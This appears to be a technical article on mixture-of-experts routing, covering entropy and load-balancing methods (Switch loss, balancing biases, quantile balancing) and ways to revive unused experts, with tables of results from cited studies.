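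Both entropies, logged for each layer, show which weight to change:

| Per-token entropy | Batch entropy | Likely state | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Collapse | A larger batch reward and a smaller per-token penalty |
| Near log N | Near log N | Uniform routing | A smaller per-token bonus, or a small per-token penalty |
| Well below log N | About the same as per-token entropy | The same preferences for every token | A larger batch reward and no per-token penalty yet |
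| Low | Near log N | Distinct choices for different tokens | No change, or slowly falling weights |

If the per-token entropy penalty is too strong, the logits can keep growing while the ranking of the experts stays the same, because the router can lower this entropy just by enlarging its weights. Its choices then become hard to reverse. With top-k routing, reducing per-token entropy to zero would leave all but one of the selected experts with almost no weight, so log k is a more sensible target. If the batch entropy reward is too strong, batch entropy stays at log N while the task loss gets worse.

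Batch entropy also depends on which tokens are in the average. With a single token, it equals per-token entropy and the mutual information is zero. With 32 tokens and 64 experts, it can't exceed log 32 if the router assigns each token to one expert with probability 1. If a small batch contains only computer code, rewarding its batch entropy pushes code towards experts that have specialised in something else. Averaging over more tokens, from more varied text, reduces this pressure.

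## Balancing the load across experts

An entropy term evens out the router's probabilities, but an expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so load-balancing methods work with token counts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same balancing loss is usually used both to prevent collapse and to keep devices from waiting for an overloaded one. The even load that the hardware needs may not be the best one for the model.

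The methods differ most in how they treat a starved expert, one that gets few or no tokens. Some change the router's scores through the gradient, while others change the selection of experts directly.

### Penalties on uneven importance and load

Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. The importance loss is a weight times the squared coefficient of variation (CV) of the experts' importance. The load loss applies the same formula to the experts' loads, using the smooth estimate that the router's noise makes possible.

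The importance loss does little to help an expert that receives no tokens. In this design the softmax covers only the selected experts, so an expert gets no gradient from the importance loss on tokens that aren't routed to it. An unused expert therefore gets no gradient from this loss until the noise causes the router to select it.

The load loss also affects unselected experts, but its effect shrinks quickly as their logits fall further below the cut-off. With the noise at its initial standard deviation of 0.69, a small rise in the logit of an expert 0.5 below the cut-off raises its selection probability by 0.44 times that amount. For an expert 3 below the cut-off, the increase is about 9,000 times smaller. The load loss is therefore much better at keeping an expert in use than at bringing one back.

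The table shows their results for models with 256 experts, four of them active for each input.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | Busiest expert's load over the mean | CV of load | CV of importance | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.80 | 3.01 | 3.04 | 39.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 35.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 35.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 35.7 |
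| 0.2 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 35.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 35.7 |

Either penalty alone brought perplexity down to about 35.6. Raising both penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0 made the load more even but didn't change perplexity. In this model, quality depended on keeping the experts in use, and any further evenness helped only the hardware. The loads started out nearly even because the router's weights began at zero, so the table is evidence about preventing collapse, not reversing it.

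### The Switch loss and why its push fades

Fedus and colleagues used a single term in the Switch Transformer:

L = α N Σ fᵢ p̄ᵢ

Here fᵢ is expert i's share of the tokens, p̄ᵢ is its average probability under the full softmax, and α is the weight of the loss. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) calls this loss highly popular and lists OLMoE among the models that use it.

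Without α, the loss is 1 when the experts share the tokens and the probability evenly, and N when one expert gets all of both. The loss can fall below 1 in an uneven layer, although *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the even state as the only minimum. Suppose two experts have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on 60% of the tokens, and 0 and 1 on the rest. Top-1 routing then splits the tokens 60 to 40, but the loss is 0.92. A logged value near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee an even split, so checking the balance requires the token counts.

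Training treats the counts fᵢ as constants, so the gradient passes only through the probabilities. For token n in a batch of B tokens, the softmax derivative at T = 1 gives

∂L/∂zₙⱼ = (αN/B) · pₙⱼ (fⱼ − Σ pₙᵢ fᵢ)

The bracket is expert j's load minus the average load, weighted by this token's probabilities. For an expert with no tokens, fⱼ is zero and the bracket is negative, so gradient descent raises the expert's logit. This happens even on tokens that the router didn't send to the expert, because the softmax covers all the experts. When all the loads are equal, the bracket is zero and the loss doesn't change the router, even if the router gives one expert nearly all the probability on individual tokens.

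Because of the factor pₙⱼ, the push on an unused expert fades as the router becomes certain, as it does with an entropy bonus. If one of two experts takes every token, the push on the other is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the unused expert's probability. At p = 0.01, the push is only 4% as strong as at p = 0.5. The push fades less under Adam.

The loss can also be too weak to reverse an expert's lead. Its gradient adds a penalty of αNfᵢ to gᵢ for using expert i. With eight experts and α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.08 for an expert that takes every token. In a top-1 layer that selects after the softmax, the task gradient contains no information about the idle experts, so the penalty has to outweigh the leader's whole contribution, not just its advantage over the others. If more weight on the leader would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.1, a penalty of 0.08 is too small, and the leader's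 logit keeps rising relative to the others.

### A bias that moves in fixed steps

Wang and colleagues left the training loss unchanged and gave each expert a balancing bias bᵢ, which affects only the selection. The biases start at zero, and after each batch they change by a fixed amount u:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(mean load − load of expert i)

The size of the update doesn't depend on the expert's probability. With u = 0.001, each step adds 0.001 to an underloaded expert's bias and subtracts 0.001 from an overloaded expert's, so the biases offset a gap of 0.5 between their scores in 250 steps. The next table compares this with the Switch loss for two experts, one of which receives every token. The scores are softmax probabilities that stay fixed while the biases change.

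| Starved expert's probability | Push from the Switch loss (even split = 100%) | Steps until the bias closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 400 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 490 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 499 |

The bias sends an expert more tokens, but the layer still multiplies the expert's output by its unbiased score. The expert in the last row would therefore receive tokens with a weight of 0.001 and learn from them very slowly, unless the layer rescales the weights. Wang and colleagues computed the scores with a sigmoid, which doesn't force one expert's score down when another's rises.

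The right step size for updating the biases depends on the router's scores. In one set of tests, a step size of 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly early in training, and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later. A step size of 0.001 worked well, but Su (2026), in *MoE World Tour*, argues that this value is specific to sigmoid scores. With softmax, the average score in a layer with 896 experts is only 0.0011, so a single step would be almost as large as a typical score. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), using the bias with a step size of 0.001 led to drastically worse imbalance as the number of experts grew.

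Some teams make each bias step proportional to the expert's load error. Wang and colleagues found that this improved balance slightly but not perplexity. In the brain-imaging model of *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), the fixed step failed to keep the load balanced. The paper replaces it with a rule that divides each expert's error by the mean load, centres the biases on zero and limits their size. The bias of an expert with no tokens then rises by about one full step, while that of an expert with eight times the mean load falls by seven. The limit stops the biases from growing out of control, but it also caps the score gap they can overcome.

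### Balancing as an assignment problem

Instead of moving towards balance in steps, a method can calculate which tokens each expert should get. Take four tokens and two experts with these scores:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Top-1 routing sends all four tokens to expert 1, for a total score of 3.0. If each expert must get two tokens, the best choice is to move C and D to expert 2, because they have the smallest gaps between their scores for the two experts. The total then falls to 2.6.

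BASE layers (Lewis et al., 2021) approximately solve this problem for every batch with an auction that stops early. A starved expert immediately gets its full share of tokens, whereas the 2013 limit on running totals only held back the most-used expert. But the auction takes many rounds in every layer and every batch, and Han and Zhong (2025) advise against this in large models in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*.

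A bias can produce the same assignment. In the example, giving expert 2 any advantage between 0.3 and 0.5 moves C and D and no other tokens. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitable biases exist for any batch whose tokens can be divided evenly among the experts, provided that ties are broken the right way. Finding those biases is harder. Starting from zero, the fixed-step rule at u = 0.001 needs about 150 steps to reach an advantage of 0.3.

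Quantile balancing, which Su introduced, calculates the biases from the scores:

1. For each token, find the cut-off, which is the (k+1)th highest biased score. An expert has to beat it to be selected.
2. Subtract the expert's unbiased score from the cut-off. The result is the bias that the expert would need to win this token.
3. Set the expert's new bias to the k/N quantile of these values, so that it would win a share k/N of the tokens.

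In the example, k/N is one half, so expert 2 gets an advantage equal to the median gap, 0.4. A starved expert can therefore catch up in about one step, however far behind it is. With more experts, catching up can take several steps, because each new bias changes the cut-offs for the others.

Su reports that the method balances even the first mixture layer, which the fixed step often has difficulty balancing, but usually has no significant advantage in layers that the fixed step balances. The method has no rate to tune. The router has to select experts with the old biases before updating the biases, because a bias computed from the current batch would carry information about later tokens.

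An earlier method, *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025), sets a maximum load for each expert but no minimum. Its biases can therefore only lower an expert's score. In Su's tests, this reduced the load on overloaded experts but often failed to bring rarely used ones back into use.

Expert choice reverses the selection. Each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it, and every expert gets the same number of tokens. In a language model, though, whether an expert picks a token depends on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculate that this can leak more than K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token in each layer, where K is the average number of experts per token and R is K divided by the number of experts. With nine layers, 16 experts and K = 2, the total is about 50 bits, and 15 bits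 are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

### What the theory of bias balancing proves

Han and Zhong show that the fixed-step bias is a way of solving the assignment problem with little computation. The method adjusts each expert's bias once per batch, making the expert less likely to be chosen if demand for it was high and more likely if demand was low.

They first assume that the scores never change. A token then moves only from an overloaded expert to a balanced or underloaded one, or from a balanced expert to an underloaded one. If u is small enough, every expert's load eventually comes within N − 1 tokens of its target and stays there. Their models have 64 experts, top-6 routing and about 262,000 tokens per batch, so each load would stay within 63 tokens, or 0.3%, of its target of 24,576.

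However, "small enough" is a strict condition. For at most one token to switch between any pair of experts in a step, no two tokens can have score gaps for that pair within 2u of each other. With 262,000 gaps between −1 and 1, at least two must be within 0.000008 of each other, so u has to be below 0.000004. Closing a score gap of 0.5 would then take more than 65,000 steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the usual rate of 0.001, although the mechanism behind it still explains why the rule works.

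Han and Zhong then let the scores vary at random and use a step that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of batches so far. They prove that the total shortfall compared with the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically with n. The proof assumes that each expert's scores are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and in their billion-parameter models the distributions stayed fairly stable. The theory explains how the token counts become even, but because it takes the scores as given, it doesn't show whether a starved expert learns anything useful from its new tokens.

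### The batch over which the load is balanced

An even load over a whole training batch is a much looser requirement than an even load within each text. Large-scale training splits a batch into micro-batches of a few sequences each, and most open-source frameworks compute the Switch loss separately for each micro-batch. Computing the loss this way has the same drawback as rewarding batch entropy in a small batch, because it pushes the router to spread tokens across all the experts even when the text is all of one kind.

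In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead added up the token counts across devices before computing the loss. When the devices together held only part of the batch, a buffer collected the counts from successive micro-batches. The table compares the results, with perplexity averaged over test sets from several domains.

| Model size, training tokens | Method | Sequences balanced together | MMLU (knowledge test) | Perplexity |
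|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B, 120B | Switch loss | 4 | 41.6 | 8.167 |
| 3.4B, 120B | Switch loss | 512 | 43.5 | 8.038 |
| 3.4B, 120B | Balancing bias | 4 | 41.3 | 8.521 |
| 3.4B, 120B | Balancing bias | 512 | 42.7 | 8.080 |
| 15B, 400B | Switch loss | 16 | 60.0 | 5.778 |
| 15B, 400B | Switch loss | 512 | 60.8 | 5.603 |
| 43B, 120B | Switch loss | 8 | 55.0 | 5.862 |
| 43B, 120B | Switch loss with buffer | 128 | 57.3 | 5.779 |

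The wider scope improved every pair and led to clear specialisation by domain, which hardly appeared under micro-batch balancing. The benefit comes from more varied text, not more tokens. When the researchers computed the balancing loss from a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with all 512 sequences. Reducing the weight of the micro-batch balancing loss barely helped, and the best perplexity it achieved was 8.154.

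The number of sequences over which load is balanced matters most early in training. In runs of 100,000 steps, balancing over 512 sequences from the start gave a perplexity of 7.199, compared with 7.383 for two sequences. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, which lost almost half of the gain. This fits the evidence that routers settle early.

These results also cast doubt on the usual comparison between the bias and the loss. Wang and colleagues reported perplexities of 9.50 with the bias and 9.56 with the loss in a model with 1 billion parameters, and 7.92 with the bias and 7.97 with the loss in one with 3 billion. But they define the loss for a single sequence, while their bias responds to the load of a whole batch. When Qiu and colleagues used the same scope for both, the loss did slightly better. Qiu and colleagues' comparison is also confounded, because the runs with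 the bias used a sigmoid and the others used a softmax.

*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) favours using a bias over a balancing loss. It measured how much the selected expert reveals about the domain of the text, and found that a larger weight on the balancing loss removed more of this information. Even at a weight of 0.4, the loss preserved less of this information and balanced the load less well than two bias methods.

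Balance over the whole batch can hide severe overload within micro-batches. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 256 experts, Neitemeier and colleagues found that the busiest expert received 1.44 times its even share over a full training step but 6.1 times within a micro-batch. A bias can't correct this, because it is the same for every micro-batch. Choosing which device holds each expert doesn't solve it either when the overloaded experts keep changing. In *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues spread the trained gpt-oss-20b over eight devices. One device received 30% to 35% of the load instead of 12.5%, and no single expert consistently caused the excess.

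Adding a small micro-batch loss to wider-scope balancing is a compromise between training speed and perplexity. In the 43-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, a training step took 1.55 seconds with micro-batch balancing and 1.64 seconds with the wider scope. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's weight reduced the latter to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

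Neitemeier and colleagues propose another local correction, load-error injection. For every token, it adds the same term to the gradient on an expert's score, in proportion to that expert's relative load error. An expert with no tokens always has an error of −1, so the push on its score doesn't shrink with its probability, although the slope of the sigmoid still weakens the effect on the logit. After 500 billion tokens, the busiest expert's local load had fallen from 6.1 to 5.2 times its share, and average accuracy was 48.6% instead of 48.3%. But in shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, every local correction they tried had a higher average prediction error than quantile balancing alone. They used one seed per setting.

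Load can also be balanced separately for each kind of input. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) applies quantile balancing with one set of biases for text and another for images. This rules out the failure that Mustafa and colleagues saw, in which all the text went to one expert while the overall load looked acceptable. It also limits how far experts can specialize in text or images.

### What large models of 2026 use

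Several of the largest open models now balance with a bias, but they differ in how they update it.

- **DeepSeek.** According to Han and Zhong, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 both use the fixed-step bias. Neitemeier and colleagues note that V3 combines it with a balancing loss computed for each sequence.
- **Kimi K3.** This model uses quantile balancing for its 896 experts. Kimi (2026) gives the removal of a sensitive balancing setting as a reason. Sorting millions of scores across devices would be too slow, so, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains, each expert keeps a histogram that the devices add together. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mentions a proof that the method can in theory reach perfect balance.
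- **Marin.** This open project tested quantile balancing on a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 326 billion tokens. Its version computes the quantile on each device and averages the results.
- **Qwen.** Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the study by Qiu and colleagues, which recommends the Switch loss with counts from the whole batch. The study doesn't say which released Qwen models use it.

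The average of several quantiles generally differs from the quantile of all the data, and it depends on how the batch is divided. Neitemeier and colleagues compute the exact quantile with two rounds of counting. In their runs of 100 billion tokens, this reduced the busiest expert's load over a full step from 1.92 to 1.74 times its share and lowered prediction error.

For a new model, quantile balancing looks like the safest choice if the layer has hundreds of experts or the fixed step can't keep up. In a smaller layer that the fixed step or the Switch loss already balances, it is more useful to count each expert's load over more tokens.

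### What balancing costs

Increasing the weight of a balancing loss can harm the main task when their gradients conflict, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes. The balancing loss's gradient also passes through the token vectors into earlier layers. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) raises the question of whether a network in layer 1 should be trained to balance the load in layer 10.

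Han and Zhong compared a balancing loss with three step-size rules for the bias, training 54 models for each to find the best settings. The balancing loss gave the most even load, with an average imbalance of 0.074, but the highest validation loss, 3.690. With a fixed step, the bias gave an imbalance of 0.089 and a validation loss of 3.654. Shrinking the step with the square root of the number of batches gave the lowest validation loss, 3.646, but the least even load, with an imbalance of 0.090. Each run made more than 200 passes over a dataset of about 100 million words, so the differences may not carry over to ordinary pre-training.

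A bias avoids the extra gradient but still sends some tokens to experts that the router scored lower, as with tokens C and D in the four-token example. Sometimes this gives a neglected expert useful training, and sometimes it overrides a good routing choice. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* tested a penalty on uneven use in a problem with a known solution. Strong balancing could reduce the share of runs that succeeded within the training budget, even when the true solution used all its components equally. It also made models harder to shrink, because they needed nearly all their experts, while models trained without the penalty needed only about as many as there were true components.

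When the load remains uneven, a system with a fixed capacity per expert drops the assignments that exceed it. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that 3.4% of assignments were dropped in Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, which selects 8 of 384 experts for each token. A token that loses one assignment still has its other experts, so the damage is smaller than in a top-1 layer. But if the drops were independent, about 24% of tokens would lose at least one of their eight experts in each layer.

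## How unused experts come back, unaided or by intervention

To recover, an expert that a top-k layer no longer selects must first score above the selection cut-off for some tokens. It must then process those tokens well enough that the router keeps selecting it for them after any intervention ends. Most remedies address only the first requirement.

### Four ways back across the cut-off

For each token, the idle expert's score falls short of the lowest selected score by some amount, its deficit. Four things can close it:

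1. The selected experts' scores fall. A balancing loss lowers the logits of overused experts, and the task gradient does the same when a selected expert makes the loss worse.
2. Noise occasionally lifts the idle expert over the cut-off. In a top-1 layer with standard Gumbel noise, an expert with a probability of 0.0001 on every token still gets about 100 tokens from a batch of a million.
3. The token vectors change as earlier layers train, which moves every expert's logits. Nothing steers this drift in the idle expert's favour.
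4. A balancing bias rises until the expert gets tokens.

A rising bias sends an unused expert the tokens that came closest to being routed to it already. These tend to resemble one another, because they all point towards the expert's row of the router. Noise sends a more mixed group. The more similar tokens should be easier for a weak expert to learn, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

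### Revival in a small image classifier

Zhang provides the clearest record of experts coming back, in an image classifier trained on TinyImageNet-200, a set of small images in 200 classes. A convolutional network turned each image into 256 numbers, and one mixture layer with 16 experts and top-2 routing then classified the image. Each expert was a linear classifier with a trainable prototype vector. For the first 15 epochs (passes over the training images), images went to experts at random. The balance loss had a weight of 0.40 and combined a divergence from even routing with a penalty on the variance of the experts' counts.

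The table shows how many experts handled less than 1% of the test images.

| Epoch | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead experts (of 16) | 4 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The number of dead experts fell from 12 at epoch 10 to 4 at epoch 80, so at least eight had come back into use. However, the count of 12 dates from the phase when images were routed at random. Random routing would give each expert about 6% of the images, so that count must come from an evaluation with the router's own scores, and the "dead" experts were training normally at the time. The fall from 8 to 4 after the router took over is better evidence of recovery, but it is only half as large.

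The recovery is clearer in Zhang's runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Without a random phase, the number of dead experts peaked at 9 and reached zero by epoch 60. With the random phase, it peaked at 13 and reached zero by epoch 80. In another TinyImageNet run, the share of images going to a group of four experts fell from 14.8% to 0.9% at epoch 30, then climbed back to 9.1% by epoch 99 while accuracy rose from 19% to 48%.

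Zhang ran a separate ablation with six conditions to find which part of the recipe brings experts back. Without the balance loss, the count stayed at 12 for 80 epochs. Experts still recovered when Zhang removed the divergence loss, the temperature annealing, the entropy bonus or the prototype vectors. Zhang's summary gives no counts for those conditions, so we can't tell whether any of them slowed the recovery.

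This result fits the first route, in which pressure on the most-used experts lets others back into use. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's main proposal, a control parameter E = T·H / (O + B). Here T is the temperature, H the weight of the entropy bonus, O the weight of a loss that pulls the router towards a teacher's choices, and B the weight of the balance loss. Zhang argues that an E of at least 0.5 guarantees that no expert dies. Removing the balance loss raises E, but in the ablation, no experts revived without that loss. The other runs don't support a threshold at 0.5 either. CIFAR-100 runs ended without dead experts at an E of 0.14, while the TinyImageNet run in the table had an E of 0.545.

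How far does any of this carry over to large language models? Several features of the setting make revival easy:

- TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, so an expert just under the 1% threshold could still see up to 1,000 of them per epoch.
- A linear classifier has little to relearn, because the shared network in front of it keeps improving whether or not the router uses the expert.
- With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0005, an idle expert loses about 3% of its weights' size over 80 epochs. At the settings used earlier for a language model (0.0003 and 0.1), the same number of steps would remove about 85%.

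Zhang also trained language models and found no dead experts, but the models' perplexities ranged from about 6,900 to 37,800. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,000, so these models had learned too little to be strong evidence about routing. More generally, a dead expert can probably return while the balancing pressure lasts and some data still reaches it.

### A video model with interchangeable experts

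The second case is much larger, but its routed experts were frozen and could not improve. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, Haiying Sha converted a trained video model with about 5 billion parameters and 30 layers. Sha gave each layer two routed experts, both exact copies of its original feed-forward network, and a shared expert that started close to zero. Training everything didn't fit on one accelerator, so Sha trained only the routers and shared experts, for 5,000 steps. Because the two routed experts in each layer stayed identical, a lopsided split between them wasted memory but lost no skill. The study therefore tests how a router gets stuck but can't show how a neglected expert catches up.

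With the first router, an ordinary linear one, about 26 layers appeared healthy after 2,000 steps, although the two experts' outputs were nearly identical. Sha blames the router, but the experts were frozen copies of the same network, so they could not have become different. In the layers that were already stuck, raising the weight of the balancing loss from 0.01 to 0.08 changed the less-used expert's share by less than 0.05%.

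Sha then gave each router a hidden layer. In the first 100 steps, all 30 layers used both experts. Later, about a third of the layers settled on a single expert, which Sha calls selective deadlock. The table gives the less-used expert's share in four of these layers. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Layer | Reported at step 2,000 | At step 3,000 | At step 5,000 | Implied share, steps 2,000 to 3,000 | Implied share, steps 3,000 to 5,000 |
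|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.32% | 12.21% | 7.33% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40.20% | 26.80% | 16.08% | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | 36.50% | 24.33% | 16.03% | 0% | 3.6% |
| 21 | 37.41% | 24.94% | 15.07% | 0% | 0.3% |

The reported share multiplied by the number of steps hardly changes, as it would if the log averaged over the whole run so far. The apparent slow decline in the shares would then come from the averaging. In that case, the less-used expert in each layer had already lost all its tokens by step 2,000, and only layer 19 later sent it a noticeable number again. Layer 4's 40% at step 2,000 would have belonged to an expert that was no longer receiving tokens. Counts for detecting dead experts should therefore cover separate windows of training.

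Raising the weight of the balancing loss to 0.2 didn't prevent the deadlock. Sha attributes this to a saturated softmax, which is consistent with how the gradient from such a loss shrinks as the expert's probability falls.

A third router used attention to look up the text instruction that accompanied each video. With this router, Sha saw some layers recover without intervention. The less-used expert's share rose from 0.11% to over 4% in layer 2, and from 8% to 18% in layer 28. In layer 8, it jumped from zero to 1.4% at step 1,650 and soon fell back to zero. About nine layers stayed stuck. But the layer-by-layer record for this router is unreliable, because its figures for six stuck layers are identical to the previous router's.

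The largest improvement came from a configuration error in an early run, which started the shared experts with the full weights of the original network. Fewer than 10% of the layers got stuck in that run. Sha concludes that a shared expert must become capable before the idle routed experts can return, and compares this to functional redundancy in ecosystems.

The way the layer weights expert outputs suggests a simpler explanation. Sha describes a router that picks one expert, and in the published code a top-1 layer multiplies that expert's output by its unscaled softmax probability. If the shared expert contributes almost nothing, the layer's output is too small unless this probability is close to 1, so training would raise the leading expert's logit. If the shared expert is a full copy, the output is already too large, so training on the task would itself lower the logit of whichever expert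 the router picks, and the router would soon switch to the other one. Sha tested neither explanation.

### Raising the score of an idle expert

The mildest intervention is to raise the idle expert's balancing bias:

1. For a sample of recent tokens, calculate the expert's deficit, which is the bias it would need to win each token.
2. Set the bias just high enough to win a modest share of the tokens, perhaps a quarter of an even share.
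3. Rescale the weights of the selected experts to sum to one. Otherwise an expert with a tiny probability also trains with a tiny weight.
4. After a few hundred steps, return control to the usual balancing rule.

Only the idle expert's bias should change. When Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026) added experts to a layer in *EMO*, resetting all the layer's biases to zero made the loss jump more than keeping the old values did, because the reset discarded the balance the layer had learned.

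There appears to be no published test of raising a dead expert's bias and then tracking whether the expert recovers. Studies usually measure how evenly a bias spreads the load when it is applied from the start of training. The quarter share and the few hundred steps are therefore only starting points.

Temporary noise can also bring back an unused expert if it is comparable in size to the gap between that expert's logit and those of the experts being chosen. For two experts whose logits differ by 5, doubling the scale of standard Gumbel noise raises the share of tokens on which the weaker one ranks first from 0.7% to 7.6%. But noise on every logit also disrupts good choices among the other experts, so adding it only to the unused expert's logit seems better.

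A higher temperature is a poor substitute, since it leaves the ranking of experts unchanged. Zhang varied the temperature of two trained models from 0.1 to 5.0, and every expert's usage stayed the same. Zhang reads this as a sign that the router had locked up, but top-2 selection without noise would give the same result for a healthy router. Training with E at 1.0 instead of 0.545 also failed to help on TinyImageNet. At epoch 40, both runs had seven dead experts, and accuracy was 27.2% with the higher E, compared with 33.4% with the lower. This is the closest thing to a test of more exploration, but Zhang used the higher E from the start, not as a burst after experts had died.

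### Copying a busy expert

If an expert's weights have decayed, sending it tokens may not be enough, and it may be quicker to replace it. The best test of copying comes from Li and Liu (2026), in *UMoE*, who fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Each layer has 128 experts and selects eight. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,024 training examples. Score each expert by the size of its output times its routing weight, averaged over the tokens it processed.
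2. Remove the lower-scoring half of the experts in each layer.
3. Fill each empty slot with a copy of a remaining expert, including its row in the router and its balancing bias, if it has one.
4. Add independent random noise to the original and the copy, with a standard deviation 5% as large as that of the weights.
5. Fine-tune the whole model.

The table shows the average score on six mathematics competitions.

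| Treatment before fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.85 |
| Copies, noise on the copy only | 33.61 |
| Copies, noise on both, router rows only | 42.78 |
| Copies, noise on both, expert weights only | 42.71 |
| Copies, noise on both, router rows and expert weights | 43.01 |

Adding noise only to the copies made the model worse than no treatment. The intact originals started with a slight advantage, and the copies' share of the tokens shrank during fine-tuning. This looks like the usual feedback loop, with the added noise creating the early lead.

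Some noise is necessary because an expert copied exactly, along with its router row, gets the same tokens and gradients as the original and never diverges from it. Noise of 5% moves a logit by only about 5% of the logits' typical spread, so it mainly serves to separate the copy from the original. A top-8 layer will still often select both. If every expert has a copy, each token is then processed by closer to four distinct functions than eight, which may be why the loss was higher for the first few steps. It soon fell below the loss of ordinary fine-tuning.

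The new experts were also useful. After fine-tuning, Li and Liu again removed the lower-scoring half of the experts in each layer. The treated model lost 5.00 points, while the untreated one lost only 0.12.

The replaced experts were weak but not dead, since they had received about a quarter of the routing before fine-tuning, and the comparison of noise types covers only one model and one domain. Still, replacing a dead expert would lose even less, so the method should work at least as well in that case. This may not apply to pre-training, where the copies would have to diverge while the rest of the network is still changing quickly.

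Other recipes use different amounts of noise. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026), a robot-control model, adds noise of 2% to copied experts. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) makes a stronger change:

1. Choose a random fraction of the expert's hidden units.
2. Find the mean and standard deviation of the weights attached to those units.
3. Redraw these weights at random in all three of the expert's matrices, and keep the others.

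Both methods start from a dense model, and all the experts begin as copies. When a single dead expert is replaced with a copy of a working one, the stronger change might help if the copy stays close to its original, but this is untested.

### Starting again from random weights

Giving an unused expert random weights avoids duplicating another one, but the expert then has to learn from scratch. Its row in the router has to change at the same time, because the old row and the old input weights had adapted to each other. If weight decay has shrunk the old row or training has enlarged the other rows, drawing the new row at about the typical size of the others gives the expert a reasonable chance of being selected.

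The evidence comes from models that gain experts during training. Jin, Shi and colleagues began with eight experts per layer and doubled the number four times, to 128, while always selecting eight. When going from 16 to 32, they compared initializing the new experts and router rows randomly with copying existing ones. The loss jumped at the expansion either way, and the final losses were almost the same. Copying caused a larger jump, but the loss settled faster.

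In the full run of 240,000 steps, which used random experts, the loss recovered within about 10,000 steps of each expansion. The final model had a Gini coefficient of expert loads (0 if they are even, close to 1 if one expert takes the whole load) of 0.50 and a loss of 1.017, compared with 0.44 and 0.994 for a model that had 128 experts throughout.

Randomly initialized experts can therefore win tokens from experts that have trained for much longer, at least when a balancing term is active and half of the layer is new. A new expert has more difficulty winning tokens when the other 127 are all trained than in a doubled layer, where many of its competitors are also new. No published test seems to cover the case of a single new expert.

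### Clearing the optimizer's memory

When an expert is replaced, the new one should not keep the old one's optimizer state. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If an expert has been idle for a long time, both averages are close to zero. When gradients return, the average of the squares can lag behind, which makes the steps too large.

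The size of this effect depends on Adam's β₂, the share of the old average it keeps at each step. Suppose the gradient is constant after a long idle period, and β₁ has its usual value of 0.9. With β₂ = 0.999, the steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen updates. With β₂ = 0.95, they never exceed about 1.1 times the learning rate.

Setting both averages to zero prevents this only if Adam's step count restarts too, because Adam uses that count to correct for empty averages at the start of training. If all the experts in a layer share one tensor, they usually share one count as well. In that case, the simplest alternative is to fill the new expert's squared-gradient average with a typical value from the other experts, or to warm up its learning rate.

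Jin, Shi and colleagues compared keeping the optimizer state with resetting it when they added experts. The difference disappeared after about 500 steps of warm-up. They used β₂ = 0.95, where the calculation also predicts little effect. Their test did not cover dead experts with β₂ = 0.999, where a reset should matter more.

Numerical precision can also keep a revived expert from learning. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores so few digits that values near 0.2 are about 0.001 apart, so an update of 0.0003 to such a weight is lost to rounding. The same update would still change a weight of 0.03. Sha solved this problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the trainable weights. After that, the norm of a shared expert's weights rose from about 0.01 to 29.5 in 800 steps.

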